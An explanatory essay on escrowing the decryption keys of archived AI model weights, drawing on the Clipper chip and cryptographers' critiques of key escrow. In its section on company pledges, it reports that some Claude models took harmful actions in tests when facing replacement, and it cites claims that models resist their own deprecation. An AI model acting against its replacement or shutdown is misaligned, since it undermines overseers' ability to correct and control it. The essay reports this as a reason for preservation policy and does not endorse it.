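# Key escrow for archived AI model weights: recoverability against exposure to theft

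## What is key escrow, and why might archived AI model weights need it?

Key escrow is an arrangement in which the owner of encrypted data leaves a copy of the decryption key, or part of it, with another party, called the escrow agent. The agent may hand it over only when a stated release condition is met, meaning an event or proof that entitles someone to receive it. For example, a law firm might keep a key in its vault and give it up if a court declares the owner insolvent. The word "escrow" comes from commerce, where the buyer of a house pays a neutral agent, who passes the money to the seller once the deed is in order.

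Key escrow is useful to anyone who has to keep a secret file readable for longer than any one employee, office or computer will last. AI companies have recently joined that group. At least one has promised to keep its old models for as long as the company exists, and it has strong reasons to keep those files encrypted.

### Weights, and why companies guard them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, describes a neural network as a stack of connections, each with a weight that determines how much the signal passing through it counts. Training shows the model examples and adjusts the weights, which stay the same afterwards. Anyone with a copy of the weights, enough hardware and some fairly standard software can run the model.

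Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. That makes the weights cheap to store and also easy to carry off.

A company that loses its only copy of a model's weights cannot recreate them exactly. Even with the same training data and code, a second run would produce different weights and a somewhat different model, because training involves many random choices. A company also cannot take back a copy once someone else has it. According to the trade news site PPC Land, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that when a model's weights are public, guardrails are difficult to apply, usage is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, ban accounts or switch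 the model off, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep retired weights secret. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi thought it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish its retired models, because the weights would reveal trade secrets. Escrow becomes relevant when a company wants to preserve its weights and keep them secret. A developer that publishes its weights has no key to worry about, because other people around the world keep copies.

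### Encrypting in two layers

Encryption turns a readable file into ciphertext, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. AES-256, a standard method, uses a 32-byte key, which can be written as 64 hexadecimal characters. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need something like 10⁵¹ years to find the right one, so a thief would do better to target the key itself or the people who hold it.

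Engineers usually encrypt large archives with two keys, a practice called envelope encryption. The archivist generates a random data key for one model and encrypts the terabytes of weights with it. She then encrypts the data key with a second key, called the archive key, stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights, and erases the unencrypted copy. To recover the model, someone decrypts the data key with the archive key, which takes a fraction of a second, and then decrypts the weights with the data key, which takes much longer.

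Encrypting each model's data key with an archive key has practical advantages. The archive key can stay inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Such devices are too slow to encrypt two terabytes of weights conveniently, but they can easily handle a 32-byte data key. A company that replaces its archive key has to re-encrypt only one data key per model, not the weights themselves. Replacing the key does not protect against a thief who already has the old archive key and the old encrypted data key. The second layer can also use a key pair, in which a public half encrypts and only a secret half decrypts. The secret half is then the archive key, and staff can add newly retired models for years without using it.

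One archive key can serve a whole collection of models. This is convenient but risky, because a single accident with the key can make every model unrecoverable.

Once the weights are encrypted, the owner can copy them freely to several countries, or to commercial storage firms that it would never trust with the model itself. A fire or a bad disk then destroys only one of many copies. More copies make it more likely that an outsider has obtained one, so a cautious owner assumes that someone already has the encrypted weights and that only the archive key still protects them.

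Destroying an encryption key makes the data unrecoverable, so reliably that engineers wipe encrypted disks by erasing only the key. A company that lost the key to its archived weights would lose the model, even if it kept a hundred perfect copies of the ciphertext. Anyone who promises to preserve encrypted weights must therefore also preserve a secret of about 32 bytes. The key is harder to preserve than the ciphertext because the owner cannot distribute copies of it as freely.

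### Backup, escrow, recovery and splitting

Key escrow places a copy of a key with someone else, under an agreement about when they may release it. A backup that the owner keeps, perhaps in a safe in another city, protects against fire and broken hardware. It does not help much against trouble that affects the whole organization, such as insolvency or a fight among the directors.

Key recovery is a broader term than escrow and covers any way to get at encrypted data when the usual key is missing. Escrow is one way, and an owner's own backup is another. Key splitting concerns the form of the key, not who keeps it. A threshold scheme, for example, can divide a key into five shares so that any three rebuild it but two reveal nothing. The owner can spread the shares among its own offices, outside escrow agents, or both.

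Backup and escrow both create more copies of a key, which makes the key harder to lose but gives thieves more targets. A key is lost when its owner can no longer assemble it, and exposed when an unauthorised party obtains it, whether or not the owner still has it.

To illustrate how steep the tradeoff between loss and theft is, suppose that over the life of the archive each copy has a 10% chance of being lost and a 10% chance of being stolen, independently of the other copies.

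| Full copies of the key | Chance that every copy is lost | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 65% |

A second copy removes most of the risk of loss. By the fourth or fifth copy, almost none of that risk remains, but each additional holder still adds to the risk of theft.

The loss column is too optimistic because it assumes the copies fail independently. Ten copies in one company's safes can all be lost in the same bankruptcy, which is a large part of the case for storing some with outsiders. Loss is also easier to detect than theft. A yearly test of the archive will reveal a missing key, but it won't reveal that a thief has photographed one, because the original is still there and still works.

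### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, seems to be the clearest public promise to keep old models. The company committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, retiring a model normally ends public access to it, while the weights stay inside the company. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number, but it called preserving the weights a small, low-cost step.

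Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. The first is safety. In test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 mostly argued for its continued existence by ethical means, but behaved worse when it had no alternative. Anthropic hopes that models will do this less if replacement does not mean deletion. The second reason is that some users value particular models, and the third is that researchers can still learn from comparing old models with new ones. The last, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

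The case for archiving does not depend on that last reason. thezvi quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismissed two of the four reasons as science fiction but was still entirely in favour of archiving weights. thezvi himself thought the first three reasons were good whatever one's view of model welfare, and added that the models are part of history.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. It is an odd test of an archive because it stayed in use. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still talk to it and developers can request access. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every later model. The original Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were retired later, in mid-June, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* (2026). Once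 a model is completely out of service, it can be restored only from its stored weights.

Some critics object to retiring models even when their weights are stored. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, argues that deprecation harms alignment and that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own deprecation. It is uncertain how much models' statements about this prove. Anthropic concedes that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers, and thezvi makes the same point about critics' conversations with models. But if later evidence showed that companies had wronged these models, they could make amends only to those whose weights someone could still decrypt.

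OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made no comparable promise that its users know of. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and business customers lost their remaining access in April. OpenAI's help page on the change covers what happens to users' conversations and customised chatbots. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, a developer who wanted disclosure rather than access asked whether the company keeps the weights of such a model, even in cold storage, or deletes them.

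In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation called on OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. As of 11 October, OpenAI had not responded, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

The question will come up again, because OpenAI retires models on a regular schedule. GPT-5 and o3 leave its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model, on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of a shut-down model as one that "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". That definition doesn't cover whether OpenAI keeps the weights. It may well keep them all, since old models are obviously useful for research, and thezvi assumed that Anthropic had been keeping its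 weights before it made any promise. But outsiders cannot hold OpenAI to a policy it has not announced.

Google DeepMind also seems to have announced no such pledge for its older Gemini models. When Anthropic made its pledge, thezvi wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. In June 2026, he still regretted in *Fable and Mythos* that the other leading developers took model welfare so much less seriously, though he was describing their general attitude, not what they store.

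### Who holds the keys, and what happens if the company ends

Anthropic's November 2025 commitment does not mention keys or explain whether the archived weights are encrypted, how many people can open them, or whether anyone outside the company holds a copy of the weights or any keys. Its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers, among other things, how the company protects model weights. But protecting a file from theft is different from making sure that somebody can still open it in 2050, and a measure that helps with one often makes the other harder.

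Companies have a decent reason to keep the names of key holders secret, since a published list would help a thief. They could still disclose that outside holders exist, how many of them must agree before anyone can open the archive, and how often they test it.

Anthropic's original commitment was to preserve model weights for at least the lifetime of the company. thezvi relayed the objection that this ties the models' fate to Anthropic's. The company has since gone further in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Fortune (2026) reported on the new version in January. The constitution repeats the pledge, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

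Anthropic stated an intent to "try to find a way" but attached no mechanism to it. A collapsing company is badly placed to set up a careful handover, because the staff who know the passphrases leave, the storage bills go unpaid, and an insolvency administrator would ordinarily see the weights as an asset to sell for creditors' benefit. If outsiders are to take over the archive, they need the ciphertext and a way to get the archive key while the company is still healthy, along with a release condition that specifies when they may use the key.

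Escrow would make the exception for legal deletion harder to carry out. If a court ordered Anthropic to delete a model, the company could destroy its own archive key in an afternoon, but it would also have to get every outside holder to destroy theirs and convince the court that they had.

thezvi's remedy was for Anthropic to commit to having others take over the burden if the company ends, and to have them keep the weights until it is safe to release them to the public. That is escrow in all but name, with the end of the company as the condition for the handover and the harmlessness of the model as the condition for publication. A court filing can establish that a company has ended. Whether a set of weights has become harmless is a matter of judgement, and thezvi did not suggest who should make it.

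## What was the Clipper chip, and why did it fail?

In the 1990s, the US government tried key escrow on a national scale with the Clipper chip, a microchip that encrypted telephone calls. The chip was meant to keep out ordinary eavesdroppers, but two federal agencies together held a key to every chip and were to release it to investigators for lawful wiretaps. A judge could normally settle whether that condition was met. The programme faded away before the end of the decade. Only some of the reasons it failed would apply to an archive of model weights.

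### AT&T's telephone box

In 1992, AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. When two owners called each other, their boxes digitized the speech and encrypted it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had adopted in the 1970s. Anyone tapping the line would have heard only noise.

Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use the boxes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly drew up a cipher system with a way in for wiretappers. The government persuaded AT&T to use it instead of DES and promised to buy a significant number of the new boxes, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the old model. Blaze calls this a personal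 recollection, and the order of events is a little uncertain. Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994), in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, a report for a society of computer professionals, describe a federal initiative that was already under way to pre-empt a device like AT&T's.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the plan on 16 April 1993. It presented the chip as a voluntary way to protect business secrets and private calls without shielding criminals. Companies had two reasons to cooperate. The Attorney General would buy several thousand devices, paid for, according to a White House directive, from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. The government also controlled exports, because US law treated encryption as a munition. Blaze recalls that companies had no hope of getting a licence to export a product the government could not break. Products with escrowed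 keys would be exportable.

In February 1994, the government adopted the design as the Escrowed Encryption Standard, which federal agencies could choose for telephone calls, faxes and data sent over telephone lines.

### How investigators would open a call

Clipper used Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had about 17 million times as many as DES.

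Denning and Smid describe the mechanism in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of five outside experts who had reviewed the secret parts of the system. Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the standard. A call worked as follows.

The two telephones agreed on a fresh session key, which encrypted that one call, and passed it to their chips. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. A chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field from the other end. The field had three parts:

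| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit number | 32 bits | Identifies the chip that sent the field |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | Lets someone who has that chip's key decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect tampering |

The chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key, an 80-bit number that the manufacturer had programmed into that chip alone. It then encrypted the whole field with a family key, which all the chips shared. This is envelope encryption again, with the session key as the data key and the unit key as the archive key, so a chip's unit key could decrypt every call made with that chip.

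To decrypt a taped call, the police would run the tape through a special computer, the decrypt processor, which removed the outer layer of encryption with the family key and displayed the unit number. They would send that number, with a certificate of their legal authority, to both escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. Each agent held half of the unit key. The decrypt processor would combine the halves, decrypt the session key and then decrypt the call. One chip's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation, because both used the same session key.

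### Why one half was useless

"Half" is a slightly misleading word, since each piece was as long as the key. The government split the unit key by exclusive-or, an operation that compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Here is the procedure with an 8-bit key in place of an 80-bit one:

| | |
|---|---|
| Unit key | 1011 0010 |
| First half, chosen at random | 0110 1100 |
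| Second half, the exclusive-or of the two rows above | 1101 1110 |

The exclusive-or of the two halves gives back 1011 0010. If a thief steals only the first half, 0110 1100, there are still 256 possible second halves, and each would produce a different unit key. The stolen half doesn't make any of these keys more likely than the others, so the thief knows no more about the unit key than before the theft.

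Cutting the 80-bit key down the middle would have been much less secure than splitting it by exclusive-or. A thief with 40 of the 80 bits would have had only about a trillion combinations left to try, and a computer testing a billion keys a second would get through them in about 18 minutes. A thief with one exclusive-or share would still have had to search every possible 80-bit key, which would take the same computer about 38 million years.

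This is a threshold scheme with two shares, both needed to recover the key. It protects against one dishonest or careless agent, but the key is lost if either agent loses its half, so the programme made several copies of each half.

### Filling the safes

Before each batch of chips, officers from the two agencies generated random numbers at their own offices. They carried these to a secure room, of the kind the government uses for its most sensitive documents, on floppy disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages. At least one officer from each agency had to be present throughout. If one of them had to leave, everyone left, and officers from both agencies had to unlock the room together before work could resume.

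A workstation in the room mixed the two agencies' random numbers with whatever the officers typed on the keyboard to generate a unit key and its two halves for each chip. It could supply about 120 chips an hour. It encrypted the halves under a key built from numbers supplied by both agencies, so neither agency could read its own half alone. It then wrote four copies of each encrypted half to floppy disks. Two officers from each agency carried the disks back to their agency, where they put two copies in the main safe and two in a backup safe. Every safe had two locks, and no officer could open a safe alone.

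According to Denning and Smid, nobody ever needed to see a key. But each complete unit key existed briefly on one workstation, so anyone who had compromised that machine could have collected every key without access to a safe. An archive key has the same weakness, because whoever splits it has the whole key while doing so, unless the shares are generated separately.

The procedure for releasing a key was just as elaborate. Two officers from each agency would carry their disks to the police, check that the decrypt processor had the serial number given in the request, load the halves of the key and enter the date the wiretap expired. The police had to erase the key by that date. If the agencies received no confirmation that they had, they would alert the Justice Department.

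NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

The procedure looks careful as described, but Denning and Smid say they did not assess how well the safeguards worked. When they wrote, there was one prototype decrypt processor, and the agencies had not yet released any operational keys.

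The agencies also regarded the floppy disks as temporary. They planned to send the key halves electronically, aiming to decrypt a suspect's calls within two hours of a valid request. Wiretaps need that speed, but a company restoring a retired model can wait a week while people travel with their shares, so Clipper's slower floppy-disk procedure is probably the better guide for an archive.

### Blaze's forged fields

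The NSA let Blaze examine the system. After its staff briefed Bell Laboratories, he and a colleague posted a sober summary of the briefing on an internet discussion group. The agency then invited him to its headquarters, gave him prototype cards to take home, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. The cards plugged into a computer and were intended for email and files. They contained a more elaborate chip related to Clipper.

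In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) examined how the chip forced senders to include a usable version of the field that police needed to decrypt messages. A sender who could leave the field out would have strong encryption that police could not read. The obvious tricks failed because the card rejected both a field left over from an earlier session and one in which he had changed a single bit.

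But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key was genuine. It could check only the 16-bit checksum. That checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string will pass about once in every 65,536 attempts. A cheat could therefore generate random strings and try them on his own card until it accepted one.

Each attempt took Blaze 38 milliseconds, so an average search would take about 42 minutes, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards working together. The recipient wouldn't notice, because their chip would accept the forged field and decrypt as usual. Investigators who opened the field would find a valid checksum but a meaningless unit number and session key, so they wouldn't know which chip to ask the escrow agents about.

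Blaze wrote a file-encryption program that ran this search in the background. He acknowledged that the delay made the method impractical for telephone calls. If both parties wanted to cheat, they could skip the search. The receiver's card could generate a field and feed it back to itself, so the sender didn't have to transmit one.

He credits Ken Shirriff, who had already pointed out in an internet posting on 27 January 1994 that someone might forge the checksum by trial and error. The government adopted the standard eight days later.

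Someone passed a draft of Blaze's paper to the *New York Times*, which put the story at the top of its front page. NIST replied on 2 June in a statement that Paul Ferguson forwarded to a mailing list (*NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, 1994). The agency said that the design's basic objective "was met", because its designers had always known that a determined user could defeat the field with enough time and trouble. It added, correctly, that the attack did not weaken users' privacy. NIST also explained why the checksum was so short. Industry had at first opposed any checksum, then accepted one on condition that the field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits. The designers had wanted 25 for the unit number but found that several manufacturers would need 32, which left 16 for the checksum.

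For telephones, the standard's first use, NIST had a fair case. Denning and Smid point out that AT&T's box gave users no way to test fields and hung up the secure connection if a valid one didn't arrive quickly. NIST's case was weaker for email and stored files, which the government was already moving toward. In April 1994, according to Landau and colleagues, the NSA had ordered at least 22,000 cards of the type Blaze tested. The NSA planned to make the production cards lock up after too many bad fields. Blaze had objected to that kind of fix because an attacker could then disable someone's card by sending it noise. A longer checksum would have been stronger, but it required either lengthening the field, which meant changing much of the existing equipment, or taking bits from the field's other two parts.

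The weakness behind this attack also applies to archived weights, though the attack itself does not carry over directly because the owner of an archive has no motive to forge its own escrow. The receiving chip accepted a field that looked right, with no way to check whether it could be used to decrypt the call. Similarly, a lawyer holding a sealed envelope can see that the seal is intact but can't tell whether the contents will decrypt a model. The owner can find out only by using the escrowed copy itself to decrypt something.

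### The argument over trust

When NIST asked for comments on the draft standard, it heard from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile. The objections were serious, but the totals overstate how many people had worked out their own view, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had gathered 225 of the comments and most of those repeated its points.

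The most common objection to the proposal concerned secrecy. Nineteen industry organizations, 213 individuals and seven government bodies complained that NIST had proposed the standard without giving details of the escrow system, such as who the agents would be. One member of NIST's own advisory board called the notice "content-free". Others would not trust the cipher, Skipjack, because it was secret. NIST answered that Skipjack had to stay secret, because otherwise anyone could build devices that used it without escrow.

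Many people also feared that a voluntary chip would lead to a ban on all other encryption. The White House fed that fear in 1993 by leaving open whether it might restrict stronger encryption if the plan failed, calling this a fundamental policy question. When NIST later approved the standard, it said that the administration would not propose such a law.

The choice of escrow agents was another problem. The White House had promised two independent entities, but NIST and the Treasury belonged to the same executive branch as the police who would request keys. NIST replied that the standard's technical benefits did not depend on who held the keys. That was true of the cipher's strength, but it did little to answer people who distrusted the holders. The Justice Department's rules for releasing keys also explicitly gave people under surveillance no rights. Landau and colleagues note that if officials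 broke the rules, a defendant could not use the violation to keep the evidence out of court.

Denning was the best-known defender of the plan. In *Encryption and Law Enforcement* (1994), she argued mainly from the point of view of the police, drawing partly on private conversations with people at the FBI. She began with the point that encryption can block lawful interception as well as illegal snooping. She and Smid argued that court-authorised wiretaps had been essential against organised crime, drug dealing, corruption and terrorism. On this view, honest users lost nothing from the chip, because most calls were unencrypted and a Clipper telephone would protect them from everyone except officials with legal authority, who could already listen in. Denning and the other reviewers of Skipjack found no significant risk that it had a backdoor or could be broken by known methods. Landau and colleagues,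 whose panel included Denning, add that the review was short and could not be complete.

The two sides mainly disagreed about whether criminals would use the chip. One industry organization and 20 individuals told NIST that this was unlikely. The government hoped that escrowed devices would become so common and cheap that people, including criminals, would use them by default. But in its reply to Blaze, NIST argued that anyone who wanted to evade the police would probably choose something simpler than his attack, such as a device without escrow. This was a good defence of the 16-bit checksum, but it weakened the case for the programme by conceding much of what the critics had been saying.

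Later figures also give little support to the case for escrow. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, by which time strong encryption had spread without escrow. Investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The count may be too low, because police may not have requested wiretaps when they expected to hear only noise. Even so, it is far below what officials had feared.

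For an archive, the main lesson of the dispute is that it matters whom the escrow serves. The government asked Clipper's users to buy a device whose spare key existed for someone else's benefit, and they could neither choose the escrow agents nor hold them to a contract. An AI company can choose its own agents and bind them by contract. But if it gave the two halves of its archive key to its own legal and security departments, it would repeat the government's mistake, because one chief executive could order both departments to hand over their halves.

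### The end of the programme, and the question of theft

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the system. In Blaze's view, key escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum, because software was making encryption almost free and the market would never have accepted the extra expense of the special chip that Clipper required. The government tried again with other designs under the name "key recovery", which cryptographers criticised in general reports in 1997 and 1998. By the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed the export rules. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete on 19 October 2015, according to the archived copy of its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994).

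Blaze's attack let users evade escrow, but it did not let anyone decrypt a call or steal an escrowed key. He remarked that forging the field made users somewhat safer, since it removed one route to their session keys. He did worry about theft, and he listed the growing database of users' keys, which would have been very attractive to eavesdroppers, among the plan's basic problems. But his retrospective, written 17 years after the attack, reports no theft from that database, and none seems to be publicly known.

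That is weak evidence that the safes were secure. The system was small and short-lived, and its keys opened only the calls of people who had bought one expensive device, so spies may never have thought them worth the trouble. Someone may also have copied the keys without leaving a trace, although the double locks and tamper-evident packages would have made this difficult. Clipper therefore can't be used to estimate how often escrow agents are robbed, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a case of stolen keys. An archive of retired models would have far fewer keys than Clipper, perhaps only one, and that one could be worth more to a thief than all of Clipper's together.

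## What did cryptographers object to, and do the objections hold for an owner's own archive?

After Clipper, the US government pursued the same aim by letting private firms hold the keys and offering easier export terms to companies that promised to build "key recovery" into their products. In January 1997, a group of cryptographers and computer scientists met at Sun Microsystems to discuss how such a system would affect security. Eleven of them wrote a report that year and revised it in 1998. They included Whitfield Diffie, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, Ronald Rivest, co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper.

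*The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, revised 1998) is still the obvious source for the case against key escrow. But it addresses a particular kind of escrow, which is rather different from a company leaving a spare key with its lawyers.

### What the government wanted

Abelson and colleagues thought most of the danger came from what the government was asking for, so they paid little attention to the engineering of particular proposals. The government wanted police to get keys without the user's knowledge or consent. Recovery, whether or not users needed it, had to cover practically all encryption, including telephone calls. Agents had to answer a request within two hours, at any time of day or night.

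The authors estimated only the technical risks and costs of meeting those demands. They did not try to judge how much recovery would help the police, or whether that help would justify the risks and costs.

### The objections

A recovery system adds a second way to decrypt the data. A thief who would otherwise have to get the key from its owner can also try the escrow agent, the police forces that request keys, or the network that connects them. Secrecy makes this worse, because a user whose key an agent had released by mistake would never find out, whereas a bank customer can see a strange withdrawal and complain. The cryptographers regarded the owner's vigilance as the first line of defence against misuse, and the government's plan removed it.

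The people who run the system can also abuse it, out of ideology or greed, or because someone is blackmailing them. Abelson and colleagues saw no reason to expect recovery agents to prevent this better than other institutions had.

An escrow agent holding keys for thousands of customers would justify a much more expensive attack than any one customer would, and every encrypted file would have to show where to find its key, which would help thieves as well as police. Splitting each key between two agents would reduce the danger but at least double the agents' costs. Someone would also have to reassemble the key quickly, and the reassembled key would be a new target.

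Telephone calls raised a problem of their own. A well-designed secure telephone has forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals a key today cannot use it to decrypt yesterday's calls. The phones achieve this by making a new key for each call and erasing it afterwards. Diffie and Martin Hellman had shown in 1976 how two strangers can agree on such a key while an eavesdropper listens. Here is their method with very small numbers:

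1. The phones openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Alice's phone secretly picks 6. It divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
3. Bob's phone secretly picks 15. It divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19.
4. Alice's phone divides 19⁶ by 23, and Bob's phone divides 8¹⁵ by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is the key for the call.

The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small, she could find the secrets by trial and error, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time on today's computers. At the end of the call, both phones erase their secret numbers and the key. After that, nobody, including Alice and Bob, can decrypt a recording of the call.

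Escrow is incompatible with deleting keys after use to protect past messages, because somebody has to keep the key, or another key that unlocks it, for as long as the police might ask for it. A spy who had recorded a year of someone's Clipper calls and then obtained the chip's unit key could have decrypted all of them.

Cryptographers also objected to the size of the plan. In 1998 there were more than 800 encryption products worldwide and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. The cryptographers expected about 100 million people to be using the internet by 2000, and a universal system would have had to cover hundreds of billions of session keys. For each request, an agent would have had to identify the officer, check the court order, confirm the target and the dates, recover the key, send it securely and record each step. The two-hour limit left little time to question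 anything that looked odd. Nobody had run a secure system on that scale, and even smaller ones had disappointed. Most escrow designs up to then, including the NSA's, had turned out to have weaknesses.

An escrow agent also has trouble telling whether a request is genuine. Criminals forge passports and other papers. Digital signatures are much harder to forge, but they depend on secret keys too. If the escrow system held the officers' signing keys, someone who extracted one could sign requests for other people's keys. In an ordinary office, the supervisor knows who is entitled to which files, and she can test a suspicious caller by mentioning something that only the real colleague would remember. An agent that serves thousands of strangers can't check requests this way.

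Customers would depend on their escrow agents for years. In that time, an agent might become careless about security, go bankrupt or sell itself to a customer's competitor. It would still be able to decrypt the customer's data, because that is the service an agent provides.

### Granularity and scope

Abelson and colleagues distinguished a recovery system's granularity from its scope. Granularity is the kind of key a recovery agent can recover, such as the key to one file or to everything a person has encrypted, and it determines how much a legitimate release discloses. Scope is the damage done if someone steals the agent's own secret.

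Suppose that a company has archived 20 models, each encrypted with its own data key, and that a thief already has the ciphertext. Here is how three arrangements compare:

| What the agent holds | Models opened by one authorised release | Models opened by robbing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The archive key, which unlocks every data key | 20 | 20 |
| A private key, used to unlock one data key at a time on request | 1 | 20 |
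| The data keys for 4 models only, while other agents hold the rest | 1 | 4 |

In the middle row's arrangement, a single theft of the agent's private key exposes every model, even though the agent hands over only one at a time. The agent also has to use that key for every recovery, which gives thieves more chances to get it. The cryptographers considered this type of design among the worst possible for robustness, although it is simple to build and might even be provably secure under the right assumptions. Several commercial products of the time worked almost exactly this way.

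Spreading the data keys among five agents limits the damage from any one theft. But the company must then pay and supervise five agents, and if it loses its own keys, one careless agent can make four models unrecoverable.

### What the authors accepted

Abelson and colleagues had no objection to backups. They recognised that owners sometimes lose their keys, but thought this mattered only for some kinds of data. If the key to a telephone call is lost, the callers can dial again. Recovery is useful only for stored data that the owner cannot reproduce, and a retired model's weights reasonably fit that description.

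For that kind of data, they listed several options. An owner can share the key among several people, perhaps by splitting it with a threshold scheme, keep spare keys in a local registry, keep an unencrypted copy of the data somewhere safe, or use some other recovery mechanism. They thought the best choice depended on the owner, and suggested that organizations with encrypted data might be best served by keeping their backup keys in a bank safe deposit box. The government's demand for near-immediate access would have ruled out the safe deposit box, "however prudent or appropriate" it was.

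The cryptographers added that small recovery systems are not difficult to build, and that many organizations already had some way of keeping their data available. It is hard to make sure a large system doesn't leak.

So it would be wrong to cite the 1998 report as an argument against escrow for archived weights in general, but most of the recovery it supports happens inside the organization that owns the data. In the normal business it describes, only a few people can recover a given key, and they often work in the same place and know one another. A bank that rents out a safe deposit box checks that the visitor is on its list, and doesn't have to decide whether an AI company has really ceased to exist.

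An archive meant to outlive its owner, as Anthropic intends its own to, needs outsiders who can judge when to release the key, and by then the owner will not be there to notice a mistake. The cryptographers' approval of safe deposit boxes does not cover this case.

### What changed by 2015

The argument started again when FBI Director James Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for police access to encrypted phones and messages. Most of the original group responded, with some new members. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued that such access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, partly because security practice had advanced. Forward secrecy had been a desirable feature in 1997, and by 2015 large companies were rapidly adopting it. A law that required escrow would have forced them to give it up.

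Another recent practice was authenticated encryption, which uses one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who obtains that key can forge messages as well as read them, so a leak from an escrow agent would do more harm than before.

Cryptographers also cited real cases of misused access systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months. They used an interception feature in a telephone switch at Vodafone Greece. The company had never bought the feature, which had arrived with an upgrade, so it lacked the auditing tools that would have revealed its use. It discovered the tapping only because some text messages were not delivered. In Italy, insiders at the national telephone company seem to have enabled the tapping of some 6,000 people between 1996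 and 2006.

Nobody stole an escrowed key in either case. The Greek case is still worrying for anyone planning an archive, because an escrowed key that sits in a lawyer's vault for 20 years is also a means of access that nobody uses or watches.

"Keys Under Doormats" also argued that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, for example, must the company give the Chinese police access? Nor was it clear who would control keys that several governments wanted.

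The cryptographers said that security engineers would normally keep extremely valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that the police's demand for speed made this impractical. They also noted that many corporations already escrow the keys to their employees' laptops, and they thought this "works tolerably well for corporate purposes" in a well-regulated industry within one country. They objected that it would not work for the whole world.

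### The case that recovery can be safe enough

Two reports from the National Academies, whose committees advise the US government, treat the danger of escrow as a matter of degree. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), published a year before the cryptographers' critique, also says that escrow deliberately introduces a weakness. But it adds that escrowed encryption protects confidentiality better than no encryption, though less well than encryption without escrow. The same applies to an archive. If a company leaves its old weights unencrypted because it fears losing the key, encrypting them and escrowing the key would make them safer.

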